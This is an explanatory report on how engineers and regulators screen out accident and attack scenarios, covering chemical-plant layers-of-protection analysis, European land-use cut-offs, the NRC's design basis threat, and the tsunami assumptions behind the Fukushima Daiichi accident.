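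Company rules sometimes account for shared causes of failure. In the typical values that Kazarians and Busby list, one relief valve fails with a probability of 0.01, but a pair fails with a probability of 0.001, not the 0.0001 expected if the valves failed independently. They do not explain the figure, but it is about right if a tenth of the failures have a shared cause. British environmental regulators, in the COMAH Competent Authority's *All Measures Necessary* (2016), compare an overfill protection system whose parts can fail from a shared cause with one built from independent parts.

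The targets apply to each scenario separately, so many scenarios that each pass can still add up to a high total risk, as they can under nuclear cut-offs. Kazarians and Busby warn that comparing scenarios with targets one at a time can miss the overall risk, especially when many scenarios depend on the same safeguards. They also point out that LOPA does not suit some accidents. Companies do not usually use it for severe floods, for example, and have to assess them another way. LOPA also does not identify scenarios, so if the HAZOP team has marked an accident "not credible", the analyst will normally never calculate its frequency.

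### Double jeopardy and hidden failures

Engineers use a simpler rule about combinations when they choose the size of a relief valve. They work out what could raise the pressure in a vessel and how much gas or liquid the valve must release. Under Standard 521 of the American Petroleum Institute (API), they need not assume that two unrelated causes of overpressure happen at the same time, which they call double jeopardy. They do have to consider one cause with several effects, such as a power cut that stops both the cooling pump and the fans.

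The rule is reasonable when people notice faults quickly. Say the reactor's controller and its cooling pump each fail once in ten years, and staff repair either fault within eight hours. The two faults then overlap about once in 55,000 years.

It works badly for failures that stay hidden. If the pump is a standby that nobody runs between annual tests, it will stay broken for six months on average after it fails, so it will be out of action about 5% of the time. The controller then fails while the pump is broken

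0.1 per year × 0.05 = 0.005 times per year,

or once in 200 years. These are the same two faults, each as frequent as before, but they now coincide more than 250 times as often. Recent editions of the API standard therefore treat an undetected failure as an existing condition of the plant instead of counting it as a second cause.

Hidden failures are common in relief systems. Many relief valves have a block valve in the line, which workers close for maintenance and may forget to reopen. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, report data from several companies. The relief valves failed with probabilities of 0.001 to 0.02, but the block valve was wrongly closed with a probability of about 0.01 to 0.04, even with a tag certifying that it was sealed open. Lay and colleagues report that closed block valves were also among the problems behind the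 most frequent citations in OSHA's refinery inspections.

A CCPS committee therefore decided that analysts should normally assume a failure probability of 0.1 for a relief valve with such a block valve, unless the plant can prove better control or installs something more reliable. At that probability, the reactor in the example bursts once in 10,000 years, ten times as often as its target allows.

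Tests can miss hidden failures too. Lay and colleagues describe a site where workers unloaded chlorine from railway cars. Every day they pressed the button that was supposed to close the emergency valves, but they never checked that the valves had closed. When a hose failed, the valves didn't close because corrosion had jammed them, and a large cloud of chlorine escaped beyond the site.

Two causes may also be related in a way the engineers missed. Bridges and colleagues give the example of a water pipe in Houston with an electric heater to stop it freezing. If the power fails once a year and the weather is cold enough to freeze the pipe during one week in 52, the pipe seems to freeze about 0.02 times per year. But cold weather causes some power failures. In the extreme case, where every power failure happens in freezing weather, the pipe freezes once a year.

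### The originators' complaints

William Bridges and Arthur Dowell helped invent LOPA and were the 2001 handbook's principal authors. In their 2026 review, written with Massello, they say that LOPA has greatly benefited the industry but that companies often misuse it. They work for a consultancy that carries out and teaches LOPA studies, so they have some interest in telling companies to do them differently, but their complaints are specific enough to check.

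One problem is that analysts pick failure probabilities from a list without checking that they hold at the plant. A relief valve in clean gas is much more reliable than one in acid, and any valve becomes less reliable if nobody maintains it. Bridges and colleagues have also seen organisations count a shutdown system with two sensors, two valves and one shared controller as two independent systems. This lowers the calculated risk because it leaves out failures of the shared controller.

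Analysts can improve the result even more easily with "conditional modifiers", the probabilities that a leak catches fire, that somebody is nearby, and that the person dies. Suppose an accident's calculated frequency is 10⁻³ per year and the target is 10⁻⁵. If the analyst assumes that one leak in ten ignites and that somebody is nearby one time in ten, the scenario passes with no change to the plant. These factors are legitimate when the target concerns deaths and there is evidence for the numbers, but not when the company has already allowed for them in its severity categories. The estimated chance that somebody is nearby can also be far too low, because people tend to gather round equipment that is giving trouble. In one accident the area contained operators, mechanics, supervisors and engineers from two shifts.

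A similar calculation can understate the frequency of accidents in batch processes. If a reaction needs cooling only during two critical hours, and the plant runs 100 batches a year, the critical periods add up to 200 hours, or 2.3% of the year. An analyst might multiply this by a cooling failure rate of once in ten years and expect 0.0023 runaway reactions per year. But if nobody checks the cooling before each critical period, a failure at any time will cause the next batch to run away, so the true frequency is 0.1 per year, about 44 times as high. Bridges and colleagues accept the smaller figure only if operators confirm that the cooling works before each critical period.

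They also worry about overuse of LOPA. They had expected companies to apply it to between 1% and 5% of the scenarios from a HAZOP, but some of their clients insist on 100%. Doing the calculations during the HAZOP takes time and attention away from finding scenarios. This seems a serious drawback, because a crude judgement about a listed scenario is probably safer than a careful calculation that leaves no time to find the next one.

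Some errors make plants look more dangerous than they are. Bridges and colleagues think the industry has tended to overestimate risk, for example by assuming a vessel will burst as soon as its pressure exceeds the relief valve's setting, and that companies have bought unnecessary safety systems as a result. They give the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England as an example of underestimated risk.

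Their most far-reaching claim is that a calculated frequency below 10⁻⁴ per year is "meaningless and not supportable". Each input may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The errors may not cancel, because the same managers and maintenance crews affect all the equipment at a plant. If all three inputs in the reactor example were ten times too low, the true frequency of the vessel bursting would be 0.01 per year, not the calculated 0.00001.

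Part of their argument for 10⁻⁴ is a weak comparison between chemical and nuclear plants. They claim that reactors have melted down about 1,000 times as often as licensing calculations predicted, but they give no source for their count of eight meltdowns, three of which they describe as unpublished. The early US risk assessment also predicted far more core melts than the one in a million reactor-years they attribute to the industry. Nobody has shown that the limit is 10⁻⁴ rather than 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵. But the underlying point holds without the nuclear comparison, because human errors that affect several protections at once can easily be more common than 10⁻⁴ per year, and few companies have the data to rule them out.

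Companies use the method to show that they meet targets such as 10⁻⁵ per year, the example target for accidents with several deaths. If two of the method's inventors are even roughly right, it cannot show that accidents are this rare. Bridges and colleagues recommend using the results to compare possible improvements. For example, the calculation can show that a second relief line would help more than another alarm, even if neither estimate is accurate enough to prove that the accident will almost never happen.

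### Cut-offs for building near chemical plants

European countries have given planners quite different rules about which accidents to consider when they decide how close to a chemical plant people may live.

The Dutch rule sets a very low frequency cut-off. Under the national manual for risk assessment, known as the Purple Book, analysts include a release if its estimated frequency is at least 10⁻⁸ per year and it could kill people outside the site. They then add up the risks from these releases at each location. The normal limit for homes is a 10⁻⁶ chance of death per year for someone who is always there. A single release below the cut-off would add less than a hundredth of that limit, so leaving such releases out has little effect on the total unless there are a great many of them.

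France uses a much higher frequency threshold but adds a condition. When planning land use around hazardous sites, its authorities can exclude an accident with a frequency below 10⁻⁵ per year only if that low frequency depends on either a passive measure, such as a protective wall, or at least two technical safeguards. With technical safeguards, the frequency must stay below 10⁻⁵ per year even if the best one always fails.

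If the event that starts an accident occurs once in 100 years, and each of two protections fails once in 100 demands, the accident's frequency is 10⁻⁶ per year, well below the French limit. The test removes one protection, which raises the frequency to 10⁻⁴, so the accident stays in the plan. This is a sensible defence against an error in the estimate for a single protection, which is one way an argument about a tiny probability can fail. It is less useful against a shared cause, such as a blocked pipe, which may disable both protections when the test removes only one.

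The reference criteria from Tugnoli and colleagues rely even less on frequency. They sort scenarios into those that planners should consider, those that planners may consider depending on national rules, and those that planners can reasonably ignore. A frequency of 10⁻⁶ per year or more puts a scenario in the first group, and a lower frequency puts it in the second, never the third. Scenarios are also classified by the type of accident and the time available to respond, and the most cautious classification applies. A sudden large release of toxic gas therefore starts in the first group however rare it is.

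Only some protections justify excluding a scenario. Alarms, automatic valves and written procedures do not, because they make the scenario less likely but not impossible. Passive barriers may, if national rules allow it. The clearest justification is a design that removes the hazard, such as a tank strong enough to withstand a vacuum.

The three approaches, and the Italian practice that Tugnoli and colleagues mention, can treat the same accident differently. The last column below shows how each applies to a storage tank that bursts once in two million years (5 × 10⁻⁷ per year) and would send a toxic cloud over nearby houses.

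| Approach | Main test | The bursting tank |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | At least 10⁻⁸ per year, with possible deaths off the site | Included, and added to the total risk |
| France | Below 10⁻⁵ per year, with a further test of the protections | Left out only if the protections pass |
| Italy, in current practice as of 2013 | Cut-offs between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶ per year | Depends on which cut-off applies |
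| Tugnoli and colleagues | Frequency, severity, time to respond, type of barrier | Included, unless passive or inherent protection changes the result |

The Dutch and French cut-offs are not directly comparable, because the Dutch one applies to releases and the French one to their dangerous effects, such as a fire or a toxic cloud. A release is at least as frequent as any one of its effects. The Dutch also add the risks of different scenarios together, so including a rare scenario may hardly change where people can build.

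Tugnoli and colleagues let past accidents override a low frequency estimate. According to their table, planners should consider a type of release if it accounts for at least 2% of the recorded accidents with that equipment and substance and has happened at least twice. In their text, either condition is enough. They admit that the threshold is arbitrary, but it is meant to keep in the analysis anything that has happened more than once.

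## Design basis threats: screening deliberate attacks

The cut-offs for reactors and chemical plants depend on estimates of how often accidents happen. These estimates are of little use against deliberate attacks, because attackers can look for a plant's weakest point and change their plans when its defences improve.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that a building has ten doors. Nine of them would let an intruder through 1% of the time, and the tenth 20% of the time. An intruder who picks a door at random gets in with a probability of

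(9 × 0.01 + 0.20) / 10 = 0.029,

or about 3%. An intruder who knows the building chooses the tenth door and gets in 20% of the time. If the owner makes the nine good doors perfect, the random intruder's chance falls to 2%, which looks like progress, but the informed intruder still gets in 20% of the time.

Deliberate attacks also undermine risk assessments that multiply failure probabilities, because the failures may no longer be independent. In the earlier example, the grid and both diesel generators failed together by chance once in 50,000 years. A saboteur who can disable one generator may well be able to disable the other, so that frequency is almost no help in estimating how often someone would cause the same failures on purpose.

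### Why the NRC's safety goals leave out sabotage

In the mid-1980s the NRC adopted safety goals for the risk that reactors pose to the public, including the limit on early deaths that NEI later used for its lowest cut-off. The goals do not cover sabotage or the theft of nuclear material. Smith, Youngblood and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of uncertainties for security-related design aspects of advanced reactors*, quote the NRC's reason, which is that there is "no basis on which to provide a measure of risk" for them. (They attribute the passage to the original policy, but it contains the term "risk-informed", which they trace to about 1997, so the wording may be later.)

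The NRC set fixed requirements for sabotage and theft in separate rules, and said it intended to keep these risks at "their present very low level". It is hard to see how the NRC could know the level was very low if it had no basis for measuring it. But the NRC seems right to have left sabotage out of the numerical goals, because an invented attack frequency could have made a plant look safer than it was.

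Some researchers still try to estimate the likelihood of attacks, and others think it can't be done. Smith and colleagues describe a method from Sandia National Laboratories that rates attacks by difficulty instead of frequency. Analysts assess how hard each attack would be and how much harm it would do, and give priority to attacks that are both easy and harmful. An owner can make an attack harder and test whether the change worked, which is an advantage over guessing at attackers' intentions. Someone still has to decide what level of difficulty is enough.

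### Setting the threat

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes that decision by defining a design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a plant must be able to defend against. Its regulations have included such descriptions since 1979, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) treat these descriptions as the security counterpart of design-basis events and suggest that AI developers could learn from both.

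The public version of the design basis threat is in 10 CFR 73.1. As of June 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical Protection of Plants and Materials* requires owners to prepare for vehicle bombs, cyberattacks, and well-trained attackers who are willing to die and may have help from an employee. The regulation doesn't give the number of attackers or the size of the bomb, because the NRC keeps such details in restricted documents. It defines separate threats for sabotage and for the theft of material that could be used in a weapon.

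*Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the NRC revised its design basis threat for sabotage after the attacks of September 2001. It calls the process generally logical and well defined. NRC staff started with intelligence reports on terrorists around the world. They set aside capabilities that were already in the design basis threat or that a foreign army would be more likely to use. For the rest, they considered which groups had shown the capability, how often, against what kind of target, and whether in a stable country or a civil war. They made recommendations to the commissioners, who decided by majority vote.

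The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later explained its approach in more detail in *Design Basis Threat* (2007), which put the revised threat into a general rule. Its staff considered tactics that potential attackers had used, discussed or trained for. The Commission did not intend the threat to be a worst case, because there is no limit to the attacks people can imagine. Relying on known tactics resembles the rule that designers should start from the worst flood on record, and it has the same weakness when the record is short. Unlike floods, attackers also have a reason to try something that isn't on record.

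Even the record of past attacks can be hard to interpret. To set the number of attackers, NRC staff analysed group sizes in hundreds of past attacks, including a few unusually large ones. Several members of the public objected that the result was lower than 19, the number of hijackers in September 2001. The NRC replied that one official US report had described four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI had counted a single act by four teams. The largest group had about five people on the first reading and 19 on the second. Deciding whether a hundred pipe breaks are one scenario or many raises the same problem. The staff also told GAO that several groups would not necessarily attack the same plant, and that a larger group would be more likely to be caught beforehand.

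The 2007 rule requires owners to be able to defend against the attackers whether they come together, in several groups or individually. This guards against one mistake in bounding, which is to assume that a plant able to stop one large group can also stop several small ones. The same mistake is possible with pipe breaks, because pumps suited to a large break may be useless after a small one.

The NRC considers the consequences of an attack, though it doesn't use attack frequencies. It requires sites with material that could be used in a nuclear weapon to defend against a greater threat than power plants must. Research reactors don't have to defend against either threat, because most of them hold little nuclear material and it is hard to disperse.

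### Mock attacks and revisions

Each owner writes a security plan for its site, and the NRC tests the plan with mock attacks. A trained team tries to reach equipment whose loss could lead to a release of radioactive material. The NRC limits the team to the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat, but within those limits it can study the plant's defences and adapt to them. This ability to adapt makes a mock attack a much better test than checking the plan on paper.

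One plant's security measures looked impressive to GAO, but some or all of the mock attackers got inside the protected area in each of three exercises. In two of them, the NRC could not confirm that the plant's strategy worked. The owner said it spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months, and the NRC judged the defence adequate in a second inspection.

The tests had weaknesses of their own. The attacks GAO watched usually began soon after the agreed period opened, so guards could guess roughly when to expect them. Each exercise also ended as soon as the guards had stopped the attackers, so a plant with strong outer defences might never have its inner ones tested.

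Passing such a test shows only that a plant can defend against the attackers the NRC has described. The NRC therefore allowed plants that had clearly won their first two mock attacks to volunteer for one that went beyond the design basis threat.

NRC staff review the threat twice a year, but the larger changes have mostly followed attacks. The NRC added vehicle bombs after the World Trade Center was bombed and an intruder drove into a nuclear plant site, both in 1993. In April 2003, it increased the number of attackers and the size of the bomb in response to the September 2001 attacks. In 2007, it explicitly added cyberattacks, after Congress had told it to consider them. The NRC can change the restricted details without a new rule as long as they stay within the public description, so it can respond to new intelligence fairly quickly.

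### Attacks left to the government

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) excludes some attacks from the design basis threat because it considers them somebody else's responsibility. The oldest example is 10 CFR 50.13, which dates from 1967, when people worried that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida. The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* does not require applicants to design a plant specifically to withstand such attacks. The NRC kept the exclusion in Part 53, its new licensing rules of 2026. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Attacks and destructive acts* applies the exclusion to any enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person".

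The phrase "other person" in the 1967 rule could easily include a terrorist, and some commenters on the 2007 rule asked why al-Qaeda did not count as an enemy. The NRC answered that the 1967 rule mainly covered attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. The design basis threat depends on what attackers can do, whoever they are, and the NRC did not use the older rule to excuse plants from defending against al-Qaeda.

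The NRC also left aircraft attacks out of the design basis threat, even after September 2001. It argued that stopping an airliner would take military weapons, such as air-defence missiles, which private guards do not have. Federal agencies were responsible for preventing such an attack through airport security, stronger cockpit doors and air patrols. The NRC said the exclusion did not mean it was "discounting the airborne threat".

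Owners still had to plan how they would keep the fuel cool after fires or explosions had destroyed large areas of the plant, under an order the NRC issued in February 2002. Inspectors found that the plans differed considerably from plant to plant, and the NRC issued more guidance and, in 2006, more orders. It also studied a limited number of plants in detail and concluded that an airliner was unlikely both to damage the core and to cause a release that would affect public health. About 820 of the 919 comments on the proposed 2007 rule called for steel barriers or similar protection around reactors. The NRC rejected this because it considered the existing measures sufficient.

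In 2009 the NRC went further for new reactors with a rule on airliner crashes, 10 CFR 50.150, which it has since moved to end. Applicants must protect the core or the containment, and must also show that the spent fuel would stay cool or that its pool would stay intact. They may use realistic analysis, as for other events beyond the design basis. Designers of new plants therefore had to consider aircraft attacks, even though the threat that guards had to defeat did not include them.

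The NRC excluded attacks by a foreign army or with an airliner because it assigned their prevention to the government, not because they fell below a frequency cut-off. This kind of exclusion is sound only if the government prevents such attacks. For aircraft, the NRC could name the agencies responsible, and in 2006 it held an exercise with several of them to confirm who would do what.

Responsibility for defending against other attacks beyond the design basis threat is less clearly divided. Several people asked the NRC to define where an owner's duty ends and the government's begins, and it replied that a fixed boundary was "neither possible nor desirable". It expected guards to keep fighting a stronger enemy, though less effectively, while police and federal forces helped. That may well be the best way to respond during an attack, but it is a worrying way to allocate responsibility beforehand,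 because the NRC has no authority to order troops to a plant and each side may assume that the other has prepared.

### Whether cost set the limit

According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), the NRC described its 2003 design basis threat as the largest "reasonable" threat that a private guard force should be expected to defend against under existing law. The limit therefore depends on what guards can do as well as on what attackers might do.

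Critics suspected that "reasonable" meant affordable. According to GAO, the NRC's threat analysts sent a draft of the design basis threat to the industry in January 2003 and collected its objections while they were still assessing the intelligence. NEI argued that defending against one proposed weapon would initially cost $1 million to $7 million per site, and that some sites lacked the land to keep a large vehicle bomb far enough away. The analysts then removed several weapons from the draft and reduced the size of the vehicle bomb to what NEI had proposed. The commissioners removed two more weapons that the analysts thought terrorists could plausibly use.

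According to NEI, the industry had spent over $1.2 billion on security since September 2001, or about $18 million for each of 65 sites. The disputed weapon would have added roughly 5% to 40% to that, plus annual costs. This is a substantial expense, but the owner of a nuclear plant could probably afford it.

NRC officials told GAO that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of which defences were reasonable, not from industry objections. Some evidence supports this account. The staff had found that bombs as large as the one in the draft were rare, and they kept a violent insider in the design basis threat even though NEI objected to the cost, although the commissioners later let owners reduce the likelihood of an insider attack through background checks and employee monitoring. GAO concluded that the process created the appearance of industry influence, which is a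 weaker claim than that the industry dictated the result. *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security* went further, saying that GAO's report detailed "inappropriate influence".

The strongest evidence that intelligence alone did not determine the NRC's list of weapons comes from a comparison with the Department of Energy, which protects its own nuclear sites. The department's officials said they had used similar intelligence to set the number of attackers. Yet for sites with a comparable risk of sabotage, the department's design basis threat included weapons that the NRC's did not.

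In 2007 the NRC denied that cost defined the design basis threat, noting that the law forbids it to consider cost when deciding what protection is adequate. It based the threat's limits on threat assessments, its own experience and the weapons that guards may legally use. It also said that the design basis threat could grow if guards gained better means of defence.

Legal limits convincingly explain the exclusion of attacks that only soldiers could stop, but not the omission of a weapon that guards could have defended against at some expense. One commissioner told GAO that he had wanted to include a weapon because he thought the defence was affordable, so at least one commissioner considered cost in 2003. The NRC's denial concerned the 2007 rule, but the requirements which that rule made permanent were similar to those of 2003.

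GAO accepted that NRC commissioners may consider what is reasonable to expect of private guards, but wanted them to set out which factors counted and how much weight each carried. NRC officials objected that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion. GAO later marked its recommendation as implemented, citing the 2007 rule, even though the NRC had rejected detailed criteria in that rule as "unduly restrictive". The NRC has good reason to keep the list of weapons secret, but it could probably publish general criteria without helping an attacker. Outsiders would then have some way to judge its reasons for leaving a threat out.

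## Fukushima: how the scenario was left out

Outsiders seldom learn in detail why a plant's owner or regulator left a scenario out. Fukushima Daiichi, a plant on Japan's Pacific coast owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), is an exception. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant, and three of its six reactors melted down. Investigators and courts have since spent fifteen years working out who knew about large tsunamis and what they did about them.

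TEPCO and its regulators underestimated the tsunami and assumed that the plant would never be without electricity for long. Each mistake made the other look less dangerous. A long blackout seemed almost impossible if no flood could reach the generators, and a doubtful tsunami estimate seemed less urgent if somebody could always restore the power.

### From 3 metres to 15

TEPCO's estimate of the highest tsunami changed several times, and it responded differently each time.

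| Date | Height | Basis | What TEPCO did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | Water level at a nearby port after the 1960 earthquake in Chile | Used it as the design basis |
| 2002 | 5.7 m | Standard method of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | Took limited protective measures |
| 2008 | Up to 15.7 m | Trial calculation from a government earthquake evaluation | Asked for further study |
| 2009 | 6.1 m | The standard method, with newer sea-bed and tide data | Raised the motors of some seawater pumps |
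| 11 March 2011 | 14–15 m | The actual wave | |

According to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), designers in the 1960s commonly started from historical records, as the American rule also required. They then added a margin by assuming the strongest earthquake on record would be stronger or strike closer to the site. The designers of Fukushima's first two reactors added no margin. They had no record of large earthquakes just offshore, and took this lack of data as support for the 3.1-metre figure. Builders then cut down a 35-metre cliff so that the first four reactors could stand about 10 metres above the sea.

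The plant was therefore protected against tsunamis up to a certain height, but its designers left out a giant earthquake close to the site. The IAEA reports that Japanese scientists did not consider a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima credible, although earthquakes of about that size had struck elsewhere around the Pacific, in Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964. The designers based their design wave on the tsunami that the Chilean earthquake had sent across the ocean, but did not ask what a similar earthquake would do from a hundred kilometres away.

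The 5.7-metre figure in Omoto's slides, *Learnings from Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident* (2016), came from the civil engineers' 2002 method, which used a standard set of earthquake sources drawn from historical data. The method assumed that no earthquake would cause a tsunami along the stretch of the Japan Trench off the plant, where the Pacific plate slides under Japan. This was a dismissal in the strict sense, but a committee had made it and built it into the method, so an engineer who used the method correctly would never have to consider whether such an earthquake was possible.

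The 2009 estimate of 6.1 metres therefore did little to confirm the earlier one. TEPCO had better data on the sea bed and the tides, but it still assumed that the trench off Fukushima would not produce a major earthquake, and that assumption was a larger source of error than the old data.

A government body had already questioned that assumption. In July 2002 the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published a long-term evaluation in which it concluded that a large tsunami-causing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench from northern Honshu to the Boso peninsula near Tokyo. It put the chance at about 20% in thirty years for the whole zone, and about 6% for any one stretch, such as the waters off Fukushima. That is a frequency of roughly

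0.06 / 30 = 0.002 per year,

or once in 500 years. The headquarters later graded its own confidence in these probabilities as fairly low, and many engineers doubted them.

TEPCO describes its trial calculation as part of an internal investigation into how to handle this evaluation. Its engineers assumed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima and found that the resulting tsunami would flood the main buildings. TEPCO and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), both thought the matter needed more study. TEPCO and other power companies asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review which earthquake sources they should assume, and the review was still going on in March 2011. The IAEA notes that TEPCO took no interim measures against the larger tsunami and NISA did not require any.

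Nuclear engineers normally place an event beyond the design basis after judging it too unlikely. Nobody had made that judgement about the 15-metre wave; TEPCO had postponed the decision. While the study lasted, the plant was no better protected than if TEPCO had rejected the calculation.

Asking for a review was reasonable, since one calculation from a disputed source is weak grounds for building a huge sea wall, but doing nothing in the meantime was much less reasonable. The IAEA recommends that owners who receive a higher hazard estimate put interim protection in place while they check it. An owner could seal doors and move a generator uphill in far less time than seismologists need to agree on the estimate, and would lose fairly little if it was wrong.

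### A blackout that would always be short

Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which wrote the guidelines NISA used, dealt with blackouts in a 1990 design guide. Designers had to show that a reactor could survive a short loss of all alternating current, which in practice meant about half an hour. They did not have to consider a long one, because the commission expected that workers would soon repair the power lines or the emergency generators.

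The reason for this exclusion was written down, so anyone could have examined it. It holds when the grid and the generators fail separately, from ordinary faults, but not when an earthquake breaks power lines across a region and sends a tsunami into the generator rooms, because the same event also blocks the roads that repair crews need.

The plant could do more than the guide required. The IAEA reports that its batteries were meant to carry the reactors through an eight-hour blackout, as long as most American plants had to withstand. TEPCO's severe-accident plans assumed that alternating current would return promptly, that batteries and compressed air would always be available, and that only one reactor would be in trouble at a time. The operators had no procedure for losing both alternating current and the batteries. That case seems closest to a scenario nobody had identified, at least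 in the documents the operators relied on.

A probabilistic risk assessment might have exposed the gap, but TEPCO's assessments left out floods, whether from the sea or from burst pipes. There had been warnings at Fukushima and at foreign plants. In 1991 a corroded pipe at Unit 1 leaked 20 cubic metres of water an hour, some of which got into the room that held the reactor's emergency power system. A storm flooded two reactors at Le Blayais in France in 1999, and the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami flooded seawater pumps at a plant near Madras.

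The IAEA says that other countries also assessed one reactor at a time, and that TEPCO's assumptions about accident management were typical internationally at the time. But Japan's rules were unusually weak in other respects. In 1992, regulators asked companies to prepare for severe accidents but did not require it. In 2007, an IAEA review team found that Japan had no legal regulations on accidents beyond the design basis, because people considered the plants safe enough without them. The team suggested that Japan introduce some, but little changed.

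### One flood, many failures

The earthquake struck at 14:46 and cut the plant off from the grid. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, and the diesel generators started. The shaking was considerably stronger than the original design had assumed, but the IAEA found no sign that it had damaged important safety equipment.

The first wave arrived about forty minutes later, and the sea walls, designed for 5.5 metres, held it back. The second came ten minutes after that and went over them. It disabled the plant's power in several ways at once:

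- It wrecked the seawater pumps on the shore. Ten of the plant's thirteen diesel generators needed seawater for cooling, so they could not have kept running even in dry rooms.
- The other three generators were cooled by air. Two of them seem to have survived the flood, but their switchgear was in a basement and did not, so they could not deliver any power.
- Water reached the batteries or their panels and connections at Units 1, 2 and 4, and those reactors lost direct current within about fifteen minutes.

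Only one generator, an air-cooled one at Unit 6 in a separate building on higher ground, went on supplying power. Suppose that each generator fails independently on 2% of the occasions when the plant needs it, as in the earlier example. The chance that at least twelve out of thirteen fail is then about

13 × 0.02¹² × 0.98 ≈ 5 × 10⁻²⁰,

which is far too small to mean anything. The air-cooled generators were an attempt at diversity, and they did differ from the others in the way that mattered for the seawater pumps. They did not differ in where their switchgear stood.

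TEPCO had also laid cables so that neighbouring reactors could share power, but only in pairs. Unit 5 eventually got electricity from Unit 6 and was safe. Units 1 and 2 had both lost all power, so neither could supply the other, and Units 3 and 4 had no alternating current to share.

The operators of Units 1 and 2 had no battery power, so they could not read the water level in the reactors or tell whether the cooling systems were working. At Unit 1, they had just switched off a condenser that needed no pumps, because it was cooling the reactor faster than their procedures allowed. They could not restart it, probably because some of its valves close by design when control power fails. The IAEA estimates that Unit 1's fuel was already being damaged four to five hours after the tsunami. At Unit 2, a steam-driven pump designed to run for at least four hours ran for about 68 hours with nobody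 controlling it. Unit 3 had working batteries for about two days, yet its core began to melt more than a day before Unit 2's.

Damage also spread between reactors. Hydrogen from Unit 3 drifted through shared ventilation ducts into Unit 4, which had no fuel in its core, and blew up the building.

The plant survived shaking that exceeded the design estimate, but a tsunami that also exceeded its design estimate disabled it. The IAEA attributes the difference to the larger safety margins that Japanese engineers used for earthquakes. It probably also mattered that a strong building usually tolerates somewhat more shaking than its designers planned for, whereas switchgear in a basement fails abruptly once water is high enough to come through the door.

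### What the neighbouring plants did

The tsunami and earthquake affected four other nuclear plants on the same coast, and all of their operating reactors shut down safely. People often cite two of these plants as proof that TEPCO could have recognized the risk.

At Onagawa, north of Fukushima and closer to the centre of the earthquake, Tohoku Electric had built its reactors about 14.8 metres above the sea. Its first estimate from historical records had been only about 3 metres, nearly the same as TEPCO's. The company's expert committee wanted a much higher site, and Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president who sat on it, is said to have argued for one because of a great tsunami in the year 869. In 2011 the wave reached about 13 metres and the ground sank by about one metre, so the reactors escaped by less than a metre. (Some water still got in through a pump pit and disabled two of Unit 2's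 generators.)

Onagawa shows that engineers with a similar estimate could choose a far safer site. But Tohoku Electric's engineers had more reason than TEPCO's to distrust a figure of 3 metres. Omoto points out that the deeply indented coastline in the north makes tsunamis higher, and that area had suffered disastrous waves in 1896 and 1933. One of Onagawa's connections to the grid also survived, so the plant did not depend on its generators alone.

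At Tokai Daini, south of Fukushima, the Japan Atomic Power Company had raised the wall around its seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres after Ibaraki Prefecture published a new tsunami assessment in 2007. The wave reached about 5.4 metres. Workers had not finished sealing the wall, and the plant lost one of its three generators, but the other two kept the reactor cool.

Tokai Daini's higher wall is weaker evidence against TEPCO than it looks. TEPCO says it checked the earthquake source that Ibaraki had used, which led Tokai Daini to raise its wall, and found that it did not produce a wave higher than TEPCO's own estimate. By that account, TEPCO had nothing to fix in response. But according to testimony at a later criminal trial, Tokai Daini's owner also started waterproofing buildings in response to the government's 2002 evaluation. That decision is much closer to the one TEPCO faced in 2008,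 and more damaging to its defence.

TEPCO also owned a third plant, Fukushima Daini, a few kilometres down the coast, and had used the same method to estimate the tsunami it might face. That plant flooded too, and escaped a meltdown largely because one power line from the grid and some of the switchgear still worked. Since TEPCO's approach led to disaster at one site and a narrow escape at another, and margins were small at every plant, the outcomes are fairly weak evidence of which company had the better method. The comparison does show that some engineers made more cautious choices at the time.

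### What the inquiries blamed

Japan's parliament set up an independent commission (NAIIC) under the medical scientist Kiyoshi Kurokawa. Its 2012 report was the harshest of the major inquiries. Kurokawa wrote that the disaster "could and should have been foreseen and prevented" (IBTimes UK, *Fukushima Tsunami Nuclear Disaster Man-Made, Investigation Finds*). The commission mainly blamed the relationship between TEPCO and its regulators, who depended on the industry for expertise and let it delay or weaken new rules. It also thought the earthquake might have damaged Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived, which the IAEA's later findings do not support.

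The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) task force had the different job of finding out what American plants should learn. In *The Near-Term Task Force Review of Insights from the Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident*, Miller, Cubbage and colleagues (2011) describe a tsunami "far more severe than the design basis" but focus mostly on the NRC's own rules. They called these a "patchwork" of strict requirements for design-basis events, separate rules for a few events beyond the design basis, such as blackouts, and voluntary industry measures for the rest. They did not think a similar accident was likely in the United States, but they wanted explicit requirements for events beyond the design basis. One result was the 2019 rule on extreme natural events.

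Miller and colleagues thus came closest to blaming the design-basis method, or at least the habit of treating everything outside the design basis piecemeal. But they wanted to supplement the design basis rather than replace it. They wanted to keep defence in depth as the main principle of regulation, and recommended that every plant re-evaluate its design-basis floods and earthquakes. They did not examine TEPCO's decisions or NISA's independence, so their findings do not clear either organisation.

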